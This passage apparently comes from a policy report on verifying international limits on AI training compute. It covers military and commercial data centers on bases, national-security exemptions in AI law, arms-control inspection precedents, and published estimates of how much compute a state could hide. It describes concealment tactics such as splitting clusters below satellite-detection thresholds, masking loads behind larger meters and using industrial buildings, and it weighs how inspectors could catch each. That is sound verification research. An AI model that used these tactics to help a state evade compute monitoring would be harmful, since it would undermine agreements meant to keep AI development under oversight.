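| El Capitan | 35 MW | 44,100 | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 100 MW example site | 100 MW | 100,000 | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP |

LineShine also beats El Capitan on a second benchmark that more closely resembles real simulations, by 22.0 to 17.4 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop), according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). Yet El Capitan could do at least four times as much AI training on less power. An analyst who knew only that a closed laboratory used 40 MW could therefore misjudge its AI capacity by a factor of ten or more. Knowing the chip type would remove most of that uncertainty.

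Most of China's AI computing is in ordinary data centers, and some of the companies behind them also work for the armed forces. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) found that at least 88 of 856 organizations involved in building AI data centers had ties to the military, the defense industry or bodies under US sanctions. The count would include a firm that sells servers to both an army and a hospital, so it does not mean that a tenth of the data centers do military work.

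The typical center on the list is also small. Strider and SCSP found capacity figures for 184 centers, which average about 4 exaflops. If those are 16-bit figures, the average center has about 4,100 H100-equivalents, and the military would need 24 of them to match the example site. Chinese policy encourages data centers to combine ordinary servers, AI chips and supercomputers, so a verifier can't rely on a site's official category to judge whether it can train a model.

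### Commercial data centers on American bases

The United States is now putting privately owned data centers on military land. The Army's offer of November 2026 covers nine bases in nine states, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina, Fort Hood in Texas and Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington. According to Cook, companies have until January 18, 2027, to apply for 25-year leases, which could be extended. The Army prefers projects that combine a power plant with a data center but will also consider power plants alone. Proposals for only a data center "will not be considered," according to the notice quoted in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026).

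If the public grid failed, the site would have to restore power within an hour and keep it going for at least 14 days. Running the 100 MW example site on diesel for that long would take about 7,000 tonnes of fuel, or 250 tanker loads. A verifier who saw large fuel tanks and generators at such a base would have an ordinary explanation for them.

Two earlier Army projects are further along. In March 2026 the Army chose the investment firm Carlyle for 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas and the data center company CyrusOne for 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. It expected the sites to begin operating in fiscal years 2027 and 2029, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). Carlyle has since leased the Fort Bliss land, according to In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*. Each project will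 cost about $2 billion, according to 李's *以土地换算力*, a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times. If that includes the chips, each site would have about two-thirds of the example site's computing power. If tenants bring their own chips, the sites could be much larger.

The Air Force made a similar offer at five bases in October 2025 and later added three bases in Alaska, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers*. Both services are following a 2025 executive order that directed three departments to lease federal land for projects of 100 MW or more, according to CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission*. The example site is therefore close to the order's minimum size. In June 2026 a House committee added language to the defense spending bill requiring scrutiny of data centers on bases, as Picon's *Appropriators weigh in on data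 centers, minerals loan* (2026) reports.

The Pentagon also wants its own data centers. Its 2027 budget request included $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers at several locations, in hardened buildings approved for top-secret work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. That would buy nearly ten clusters at the example site's estimated cost of $3 billion each, although hardened buildings would cost more. The sites would be closed but not hidden, since the Pentagon announced them in a public budget.

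Parts of the Pentagon's modernization plan for 2027 depend on a further $350 billion that Congress may not provide. Lackey (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that senior Republicans have cast doubt on the bill that would supply the money. Lackey's company sells military planning software and has an interest in how the Pentagon divides its AI budget.

### Mixed military and commercial use

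Whether a commercial data center on a base is a closed site depends on where the fence runs. The Air Force intends to move the base perimeter where feasible, so that staff can reach the data center without passing through military security. Where that isn't feasible, staff will have to meet the base's security requirements, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. An inspector could visit a data center outside the fence much like any other commercial building, but would need the base commander's permission to reach one inside it.

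Fencing off a commercial data center on a military base does not prevent the military from using its computers. The Air Force says its sites will mainly serve commercial customers and does not guarantee that it will use them itself. The Army, by contrast, is offering developers land in exchange for access to computing power, according to Nieberg (2026), in *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*. Its long-term plan is for campuses that combine commercial computing, sensitive military data and power plants. An operator can reassign a block of accelerators from a commercial customer to a military one with a few commands, without changing anything outside the building, so a commercial hall could be doing secret work a month after inspectors visited it.

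Shared power and cooling make outside measurements less useful, as they do when a data center stands next to a power station. Suppose a base has a 300 MW plant that supplies a declared commercial cluster of 200 MW and a closed military building of 100 MW. If the commercial cluster ran below its declared power, the military building could use the difference without raising the total.

Commercial data centers on a military base also give it an innocent reason to use far more electricity than its homes and offices need. New substations, cooling equipment and deliveries of accelerators look normal at a base that hosts several hundred megawatts of legitimate computing, so analysts lose some of their best clues to a hidden data center.

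Private ownership creates records that a secret government project might avoid. Lenders want to know what they are financing, chip suppliers keep invoices, and the Air Force requires environmental reviews of projects on its land. These records could show how many accelerators reached a base, and perhaps who owned them. They would be much less useful for finding out who was using the chips on a particular day, because the operator would hold that information and the military could classify it.

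## National-security exemptions from declaration and inspection

A verifier who has found a cluster on a military base still needs permission to enter. Neither European nor American AI rules give foreign inspectors that permission, and most exempt military computing entirely.

### What current AI rules leave out

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to *Article 2 Scope*. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on who runs it, so it applies to a private contractor's system as much as to an army's. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, simplified other parts of the Act but left the exclusion in place.

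*Recital 24* of the EU AI Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the exemption for military and national-security uses on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a better framework for military AI. A company that sells one system to both an army and a hospital must comply with the Act, but the army's own use stays exempt. A military system comes under the Act once it is used for police work. An analysis on Verfassungsblog, a legal website, warns that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover.

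A defense ministry that trained a model for its own use would have a second exemption, because the EU AI Act also excludes research, testing and development before release. The Act also has no register of clusters. Its closest requirement is that developers of general-purpose models notify the European Commission if they use more than 10^25 FLOP in training. The 100 MW example site would pass that threshold in just over a day.

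The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, wrote the first international treaty on AI, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024). The convention excludes national defense entirely. It lets each party choose not to apply it to national security activities, on the understanding that those activities still respect international law and democratic institutions. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In the autumn of 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States but not China, according to the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Only the EU had ratified it, and it needs five ratifications to take effect.

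The United States came closest to a declaration regime. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to make owners of large clusters report each cluster's location and total computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations a second in one data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits a second. In 16-bit arithmetic that is about 101,000 H100-equivalents, so the example site would have fallen 1 percent short. In 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, the site would have been well over the threshold.

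The order applied to companies, individuals and "other organizations or entities", and its reporting clause did not explicitly exempt the military. The Commerce Department's proposed rule to implement it (Federal Register, 2024) was narrower, covering citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the country, and entities organized under American law. That definition does not mention federal agencies and fits them poorly. A contractor that runs a weapons laboratory might have counted, but El Capitan, the supercomputer at one such laboratory, is too slow to reach the threshold. The department expected no more than 15 companies to qualify. They would have sent confidential quarterly reports to the US government, which other states would not have seen.

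President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. His June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. It bars using that arrangement to create mandatory licensing and has no provision for reporting clusters. Three days later, Trump told the security agencies in a memorandum to adopt AI faster, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

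| Text | Status | Closest duty to declaring a cluster | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Notify the Commission of models trained with over 10^25 FLOP | Systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes; research before release |
| Council of Europe convention | Not in force | None | National defense; national security, if a party chooses; most research before release |
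| US order of 2023 | Rescinded in 2025 | Report the location and computing power of large clusters | Federal agencies, in effect, under the proposed rule |
| US order of 2026 | In force | None | All clusters |

These exemptions are weaker evidence that a future treaty would exempt military sites than they appear. The EU has no authority over its members' armies, and the Council of Europe's statute excludes national defense from its remit. Neither was trying to limit what armed forces build. Governments worried enough to limit AI training worldwide would be negotiating arms control, and under past arms control agreements, governments have sometimes let each other inspect military bases.

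### The argument against any exemption

The case against exempting closed sites has three premises and a conclusion:

1. States will insist on keeping some sites closed.
2. A closed site can hold a large cluster.
3. Outsiders cannot tell permitted from forbidden computing at a closed site.
4. Therefore, an exemption for closed sites defeats any limit on AI training.

States will want to keep some sites closed to inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and designs its proposals around that assumption. It is less clear how firmly states will insist on keeping these sites closed. The United States and the Soviet Union once considered their missile bases too secret for foreigners, but later each let the other's officers count warheads there. A missile base has only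 one function, though, while a cluster at an intelligence agency may hold intercepted messages, the names of agents and war plans on the same disks. An inspector who learned what the cluster was computing would learn much more than one who counted warheads.

Closed sites can hold large clusters. El Capitan alone has the computing power of about 44,100 H100s. Armed forces may not need that much, because most military uses of AI involve running a finished model. A state could train that model at a declared site under inspection and then copy it to the closed site. This would work for a model that analyzes satellite images, but not for an agency that wanted to train on secret data. Running a finished model can also take many chips, since a popular one can need as many to serve its users as it needed for training.

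Outsiders who can't enter a closed site probably can't tell what it is computing, since a machine like El Capitan draws similar power whether it is simulating warheads or training a model. But a verifier may not need to know what the chips are doing if the site has too few of them to break the limit.

An unlimited exemption defeats the limit, because a state can move any forbidden project to an exempt site. If the exemption covers a fixed number of chips, the state can run only the forbidden projects those chips can handle. The table again assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed.

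| Exempt H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | 117 days |

Under the looser cap of 10^27 FLOP, each party could exempt 10,000 H100-equivalents without much danger at first. Under the cap of 10^24 that Scher and colleagues propose, even 100 would be too many, since they could break the cap three times a year. A strict agreement could therefore exempt almost no military chips. Better algorithms would also reduce the number that a looser agreement could safely exempt. At the rate of progress assumed earlier, 10,000 exempt chips could do three years from now what takes 270,000 today.

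### Nuclear material for submarines

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear weapons for most of its members but allows them nuclear-powered submarines. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement therefore lets a state withdraw uranium from inspection for a military use other than explosives. The state must tell the IAEA what it is doing, promise not to make weapons with the material, and keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material. Safeguards apply again when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency's consent covers only timing and reporting. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or to learn classified details about it.

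The exemption is a large loophole because a submarine that runs on weapons-grade uranium may carry several hundred kilograms of it, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. No state used the exemption in its first half-century. Canada considered using it in the 1980s but then gave up its plan for nuclear submarines. Australia and Brazil, which both want such submarines, have been negotiating arrangements with the IAEA.

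An AI agreement could copy the clause by having each party report the number and type of accelerators its armed forces hold, without saying what they are used for. The copy would be weaker in one way, because an operator can reassign an accelerator in seconds, while uranium sealed in a working submarine reactor is hard to reach and removing it would mean shutting the submarine down for a long time.

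### Managed access

After inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden, the IAEA's members agreed on stronger rules in 1997, known as the Additional Protocol. Under it, inspectors can visit many places that hold no declared nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice. A state may ask for managed access, in which it covers equipment or steers inspectors away from secrets. But these arrangements must not prevent the agency from giving credible assurance that nothing undeclared is going on there.

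An extra clause in the American version of the protocol lets the United States exclude any activity of "direct national security significance" and the places and information associated with it. This does little harm to the nuclear treaty, because the treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons and inspectors there have no secret bomb program to look for. In an AI agreement that bound the United States and China equally, the same clause would exempt the sites that most needed inspection.

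### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members the strongest right to inspect a suspected site. Any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, including a military base, and the other state has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can stop a request only if three-quarters of the council's members vote within 12 hours that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

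The procedure is too slow for inspecting computers. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and it may take up to 108 hours after that to let them into the site. In those five days the example site could exceed the strictest proposed cap about 40 times. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and the inspectors can then check trucks at the exits, so moving 770 racks would be difficult. But the inspectors may not search people or private cars leaving the site, so someone could carry out a finished model on a pocket-sized drive.

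The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host protect its secrets by removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers, and letting inspectors choose only a sample of the buildings. These measures do little to hinder a search for nerve gas, because inspectors can still take a sample from a pipe. Logging off the computers would be a bigger obstacle at a data center, where inspectors come to examine them. The host would have to offer another way to settle the inspectors' questions, and the inspectors could still count the chips.

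No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States has publicly accused several members of breaking the convention but has not requested an inspection of any of them. A request is a formal accusation, and the accuser may have to reveal how it came by its suspicion. The accused can respond with a request of its own. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish, and a guilty host that cleaned up in time can cite their report. Members have dealt with suspicions more quietly, such as through private consultations and missions that the host agrees to. After 29 years without a request, a state with something to hide has little reason to expect one, although the right to request an inspection may have deterred some violations.

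### Counting warheads at missile bases

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, handled suspicion better by making inspections routine. Each side could carry out up to 18 a year without giving a reason. The two sides had carried out 328 inspections by March 2020, when the pandemic interrupted them.

At a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked one missile, and the crew exposed its front end but kept the warheads covered. The inspectors could count the shapes under the covers but not see the warheads' design. If the host said one of the objects was not a warhead, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

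The same method would work for racks of accelerators. Suppose the host of a closed site declares how many chips each of its 770 racks contains, but has put extra chips in a tenth of them. Inspectors who open 20 racks at random have a chance of

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

of finding at least one false entry, and they don't need to know what the chips are computing. They would miss a second hall elsewhere on the base, however. New START had the same weakness, since its inspectors went only to declared bases. Both sides relied on satellites to find anything else, which works better for silos than for buried data centers.

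A country can withdraw its consent to inspections. In August 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to resume inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States. It suspended its participation in the treaty six months later, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### Parchin

The longest public dispute over access to a military site concerned Parchin, a complex southeast of Tehran where Iran makes and tests explosives. The IAEA had no general right of access to it. Iran voluntarily let inspectors in twice in 2005 and allowed them to choose which buildings to visit. They saw nothing unusual, and their samples contained no nuclear material. But Parchin has hundreds of buildings, and the inspectors had not chosen the one at the center of the dispute.

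In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported information from member states that Iran had installed a large steel chamber at Parchin in 2000. Engineers can use such a chamber to test the explosives that set off a nuclear bomb. In early 2012 the agency asked to see the building. Iran refused, saying that Parchin was an ordinary military site and that inspectors had already been there. Satellite images from the following months showed workers tearing down neighboring structures, removing soil and washing out the building. The agency did not demand a special inspection, although Iran's basic safeguards agreement allowed it to. When it demanded one in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

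The visit finally took place in September 2015, as part of the wider deal on Iran's nuclear program. Iranian technicians took the samples while the agency monitored them, which critics considered far too generous. The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, then walked through the empty building. The samples contained two particles of uranium that appeared to be man-made, too few to prove anything. The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building as a chemical store, and that the work since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to check. Its board closed the investigation that December.

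Parchin is the hard case because the International Atomic Energy Agency waited more than three and a half years for access despite having almost every other advantage. It knew the exact building, had a specific suspicion, and could watch the site from above. In that time, the example site could have completed 11 training runs at the loosest proposed cap, and those runs would have left no particles for inspectors to find.

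Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could presume a violation when a party won't cooperate, and could make the refusal itself a breach. How much a refusal proves depends on how often innocent states refuse too. Suppose that 10 of 100 closed sites hide a forbidden cluster and that nine of those ten hosts refuse an inspection. If half of the 90 innocent hosts also refuse, to protect other secrets, only one refusal in six comes from a guilty host. If managed access reassures innocent hosts enough that only 5 percent of them refuse, two refusals in three come from guilty hosts. These numbers are invented, but they show why a verifier gains from protecting the host's secrets. Iran's refusal probably meant less than it seemed to, since many states would keep foreigners out of an explosives factory.

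### Proposed rules for military computing

The simplest approach, proposed by Scher and colleagues, is to have no exemption. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, because remote methods are not yet good enough. Intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections would help to find undeclared chips. The proposal describes carve-outs for safe, narrow uses of AI, such as self-driving cars, but none for armies.

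El Capitan, the computer that the United States uses to simulate its warheads, is about 2,750 times over the proposal's limit. The United States would have to dismantle it or let Chinese inspectors stay beside it. Governments might make such large concessions if they believed that the alternative was extinction, which the proposal is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet.

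A less demanding rule would let each party keep a fixed number of military accelerators and have inspectors count them. This combines the submarine clause with the New START method, and the earlier table suggests it could work only under a loose cap. The rule would also require good records of the chip supply, because a party could declare 10,000 accelerators in one building and hide 50,000 in another. Negotiators would have to lower the number as algorithms improved, and armed forces would resist giving up chips they already had.

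Inspectors could also stay outside the fence and measure what crosses it. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived for 13 years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors lived outside one in Utah. They could check any vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile. At a data center, inspectors would have to check every van, since an eight-chip server fits in one. They could also meter the power line. A site that never draws more than 10 MW can run only about 12,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Colossus 2, although newer chips would raise that number. The meter would not measure power from generators inside the fence, so inspectors would also have to watch for fuel.

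Perimeter checks work best if a base has few other reasons to use power. Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites, where possible, as a good practice. The US Army plans to do the opposite by putting commercial data centers on its bases. Moving the large clusters off the bases would cost money but expose few secrets, and it would leave a verifier with much smaller closed sites to worry about.

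Harack and colleagues also want to make inspection acceptable at the most secret sites, because they assume that a future treaty may have to cover them. Their main scheme needs simple devices in each data center that record evidence of what the chips are doing, and a separate data center that both sides have examined and trust. Neither exists yet. The trusted data center would compare the evidence with the owner's claims and report only whether the rules had been kept, so no foreign official would see the data. They think this could work after about five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in weapons, because weapons move around and their owners have more to hide.

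Baker and colleagues propose similar equipment that could be fitted to existing chips. Network taps would copy the traffic between accelerators, and power sensors would show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing. They think states could use these devices to check compliance with rules such as limits on military AI, but warn that a determined state could probably defeat them without much more research. Their other methods, whistleblowing and interviews, need little new technology but would be weakest on a military base, where staff have security clearances and could go to prison for talking.

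The host would also fear that the taps contained hidden transmitters, and the verifier would fear that the host had tampered with them. Both could take apart a random sample before installation, but a weapons laboratory might still refuse to connect any foreign-approved equipment to a classified network.

A closed cluster is easiest to check when it is switched off, because no secret work is running for inspectors to see. They could seal the power switches and doors, install cameras, and return to examine the seals. Under a 1997 agreement, Russia and the United States monitored each other's shut-down plutonium reactors in much this way, including those inside the mountain at Krasnoyarsk-26. A power meter alone would not be enough, because sixteen H100-equivalents draw about 16 kilowatts, less than the lights and drainage pumps of a large underground site.

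A shutdown would deprive the host of all use of the machine, so it suits spare clusters better than the one that a weapons laboratory relies on. It is also easy to reverse. A host that broke the seals could resume training at the example site within hours. Other states would learn of the agreement's collapse from the inspectors' alarm, but only shortly before the site passed the strictest cap. Storing the chips under seal in another country would give weeks of warning, but few armed forces would agree to that.

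## Published estimates of how much compute could be hidden

Inspectors can count and seal only the chips that a state has declared or that somebody has found. Several groups have estimated how many more a state could hide. Their estimates range from 10,000 to nearly 3 million H100-equivalents, largely because some cover a single site and others all the chips that escape monitoring.

### The 10 MW limit

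Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most undisguised data centers of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, mainly from satellite images. A site of that size draws about 10 MW, and smaller ones are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents that a state is actively hiding, although they consider 100,000 difficult to conceal. The 100 MW example site is at the top of that range.

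The amount of compute that can be hidden depends on cooling equipment. Tall cooling towers on the ground make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter data center looks odd. A 0.1 MW data center can use packaged air conditioners, which 43 percent of American commercial buildings also have.

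Parshall puts the number of commercial buildings in the United States at 5.9 million, so the three percent of smaller ones with a cooling tower come to roughly 177,000 buildings. Many of those towers are probably compact rooftop units, but an analyst would have to look at each image to tell.

The evidence for the 10 MW limit comes from one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that uses satellite images to identify data centers. It detected every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample included nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier could begin to fail anywhere in that range.

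Four misses are also too few to show that the classifier can't detect small sites. A classifier that detects half of them would miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The classifier found every large site, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many there were, so that result is hard to judge. If there were 20, a classifier that normally misses one in ten would still have a 12 percent chance of finding them all.

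They also give no false-alarm rate. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of the United States would produce about 5,900 false leads. A program that recognizes data centers built in the open may also be useless for finding one inside a mountain. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on a single analysis and that they have barely studied concealment. Parshall's 10 MW figure comes from them, so it is not independent support.

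More efficient chips will weaken the limit, because the cooling equipment a site needs depends on its power draw, not its computing power. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in computing per watt of about 1.6 times a year. If that continued for five years, a 10 MW site could hold about 105,000 H100-equivalents, as much computing power as the example site has now.

### Chips without a known owner

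Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate the largest possible hidden cluster from the number of chips that nobody can trace. They start from Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers, which covers sites holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says its researchers find sites through news, satellite images and their own earlier work. Epoch AI admits in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some sites will be too obscure to find this way. Most of the other 85 percent of chips are not secret, since the catalog includes only large sites.

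Ownership records cover far more of the chips, and Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace most of these too, leaving about a million untraced. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. If each chip equals one H100, the limit is ten times the size of the example site.

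The reduction from 4.5 million chips to one million is a guess. A bigger weakness is that a known owner can still hide chips. If a government borrowed 100,000 accelerators from a large cloud company, the ownership records might not change. On the other hand, the untraced chips probably belong to thousands of ordinary buyers, and nothing suggests anyone has gathered a million of them in one place.

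### Estimates of the total hidden stock

A member of the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but says that "nobody knows." Some would be chips that a state hid before the agreement, and others might be gaming chips that someone bought up and modified. The number should fall over time as chips break and inspectors find more of them.

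MIRI thinks the remaining stock would probably be too small to be a major concern. Yet in 28 hours, even 10,000 H100-equivalents in one cluster could exceed the treaty's limit on a training run. MIRI therefore also wants to restrict AI research, so that a hidden project would have fewer new methods to use.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Its supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could divert chips amounting to 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power if it began a year before the deal. The estimate assumes that both governments are competent and that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation, though American officials might strongly suspect one.

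In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so those percentages would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. They would be 39,000 to 550,000 of the roughly 39 million likely to exist in early 2027, which is close to MIRI's range.

| Estimate | What it measures | H100-equivalents | Number of example sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten, from detection methods | One hidden site they can't rule out | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.1 to 1 |
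| Koopmanschap and Barten, from ownership records | Upper limit on one hidden cluster | About 1 million | About 10 |
| MIRI | All chips that escape monitoring | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.1 to 5 |
| Covert-project supplement, for 2029 | Chips China could divert, before later detection | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 2 to 28 |

The supplement's range covers only the diversion of chips, but a hidden project would also have to run them for years without being caught. The scenario team thinks others would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, the size in one branch of the scenario, but is less sure of this than of detection in later years. It expects lie detectors and new ways of checking computers without exposing secrets to settle whether a hidden project exists by 2040. Members of the team disagreed about covert projects while writing the scenario, and they still consider their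 model very uncertain.

According to one proposal, 500,000 hidden chips would be less worrying than the number might suggest, because they would be only 0.25 percent of the world's total. The proposed deal would let the declared stock of chips grow but hold back new algorithms, since a hidden project can copy a published algorithm but can't copy chips. A critic replies that the large declared stock is itself a danger, because a government that secretly trained a more capable system could break the deal and run many copies of the system on the declared clusters. In a world with few chips, the government would have nowhere to run that many copies.

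### Whether to follow the chips or search for sites

Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips, because they think a state that already had 5,000 AI chips could probably hide a cluster of them. Such a cluster draws about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes and less than the 10 MW at which satellites can reliably detect a data center. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips, as many as the example site. Even if splitting the work raised the cost of a training run by 30 percent, a government determined to cheat could afford it.

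They also argue that a search for data centers would mostly find ones doing work other than AI. In 2024, AI used less than a fifth of data centers' electricity, and some of the other buildings held classified government networks that no state would want inspected. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories made the relevant chips. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise expect chip tracking to keep working as agreements lower their limits, because one chip is as easy to track as a thousand.

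Chip tracking misses chips that owners bought before it began, and Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement would benefit from both methods. The disagreement is about which method a verifier should rely on when the two conflict, for example when customs records show that chips are missing but no satellite image shows where they went.

Some people expect spies to find what other methods miss. In the debate about *AI 2040*, one participant put the chance that espionage would expose a covert project at over 70 percent, in a world where the leading powers had already dismantled their chip industry. Countries frightened enough to do that would probably bomb the site, and both governments would know it. The hidden chips would also wear out in about five years, with no replacements. MIRI similarly argues that leaders who believed superintelligence would kill everyone would threaten to destroy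 any AI infrastructure they couldn't inspect.

The 70 percent is a personal judgment, and the record of secret nuclear sites only partly supports it, because informants exposed many of those sites but often years late. Another participant objected that fear of AI does not remove the temptation to cheat. Each government could gain an advantage from a system slightly more powerful than the agreed limit. If both became more afraid, they would agree on a lower limit, but each would still have a reason to exceed it.

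Another doubt in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan concerns efficiency. If Chinese officials worked inside American laboratories and Americans inside Chinese ones, both governments would learn of any discovery that allowed superintelligence to be built with far less compute. Each could then use the method in secret, and espionage aimed at large projects would be little help in finding a small one.

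### Many small sites

Splitting a cluster makes each site less conspicuous but gives inspectors more sites to find. Parshall has calculated how this works out in the United States, for operators who hide their chips behind the electricity meter of a larger business. A group of 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts with cooling, and about 235,000 American sites use enough power to mask it. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP in two years would take about 131 such groups. If inspectors visit sites at random,

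chance of finding at least one group = 1 − (1 − share of sites visited)^(number of groups)

To reach 95 percent, inspectors would have to visit 2.3 percent of the sites, or about 2,650 a year for two years. This is manageable, since American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year.

By this calculation, inspectors have the advantage when the forbidden run is large. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the operator needs only 13 groups, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year. For 10^27 FLOP, the operator could use one site of about 20,000 H100s drawing 32 MW, but inspectors could take a few months to visit all of the roughly fifty industrial sites large enough to mask that power draw.

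Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at some 4,000 sites, each drawing roughly 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the power customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

BC Hydro wanted to catch the growers, but a state hiding its own cluster can tell its utility to ignore the power use. Parshall's results apply where the verifier trusts the meters. They leave out sites that generate their own power and assume that every visit to the right building uncovers the chips. They are therefore good evidence that a private company would struggle to train a large model in secret inside a cooperative country, but much weaker evidence about a hostile government.

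### Underground sites compared with other hiding places

Teague and colleagues studied data centers in sealed pods on the seabed and concluded that a state would find it easier to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building. Their example site would need 50 pods of 2 MW each. Building the pods takes the same skill in making pressure hulls as building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle power cables. Analysts already track these ships by radar and by the position signals they broadcast.

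Repairs are the biggest obstacle, because parts of a large training cluster fail constantly and nobody can fix them inside a sealed pod 35 meters down. The operator would have to install a lot of spare equipment or keep lifting pods to the surface with a crane barge, which would be in plain view. Once running, though, the pods could be very hard to find, because moving seawater disperses their heat.

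| Hiding place | Construction | Repairs | Best opportunity for a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial building | Ordinary deliveries and building crews | Easy | Power and heat while it runs, or a visit |
| Mine or cavern | Digging, unless the space already exists | Easy once inside | Digging, then power and heat |
| Underwater pods | Pressure hulls and specialized ships | Very hard | Shipyards, cable ships and repair trips |

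Teague and colleagues rank industrial buildings as the easiest place to hide a data center. Trucks and workers arrive at such buildings every day, and the owner does not have to dispose of excavated rock. The researchers ranked the options by judgment and analyzed only the underwater case in detail, so the ranking is no more than a reasonable starting point.

For the example site, the ranking seems right about secrecy, because heat and power use are easier to explain innocently in a factory district than in a mountain. A state that doesn't need protection from bombs may therefore choose a factory, so a verifier who concentrates on tunnels could be searching in the wrong place.

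### Combining separate chances of discovery

No single method needs to be reliable if a verifier has several. Suppose that thermal images, electricity records, signs of digging and informants each have a 40 percent chance of exposing the example site. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.4)^4 ≈ 87%

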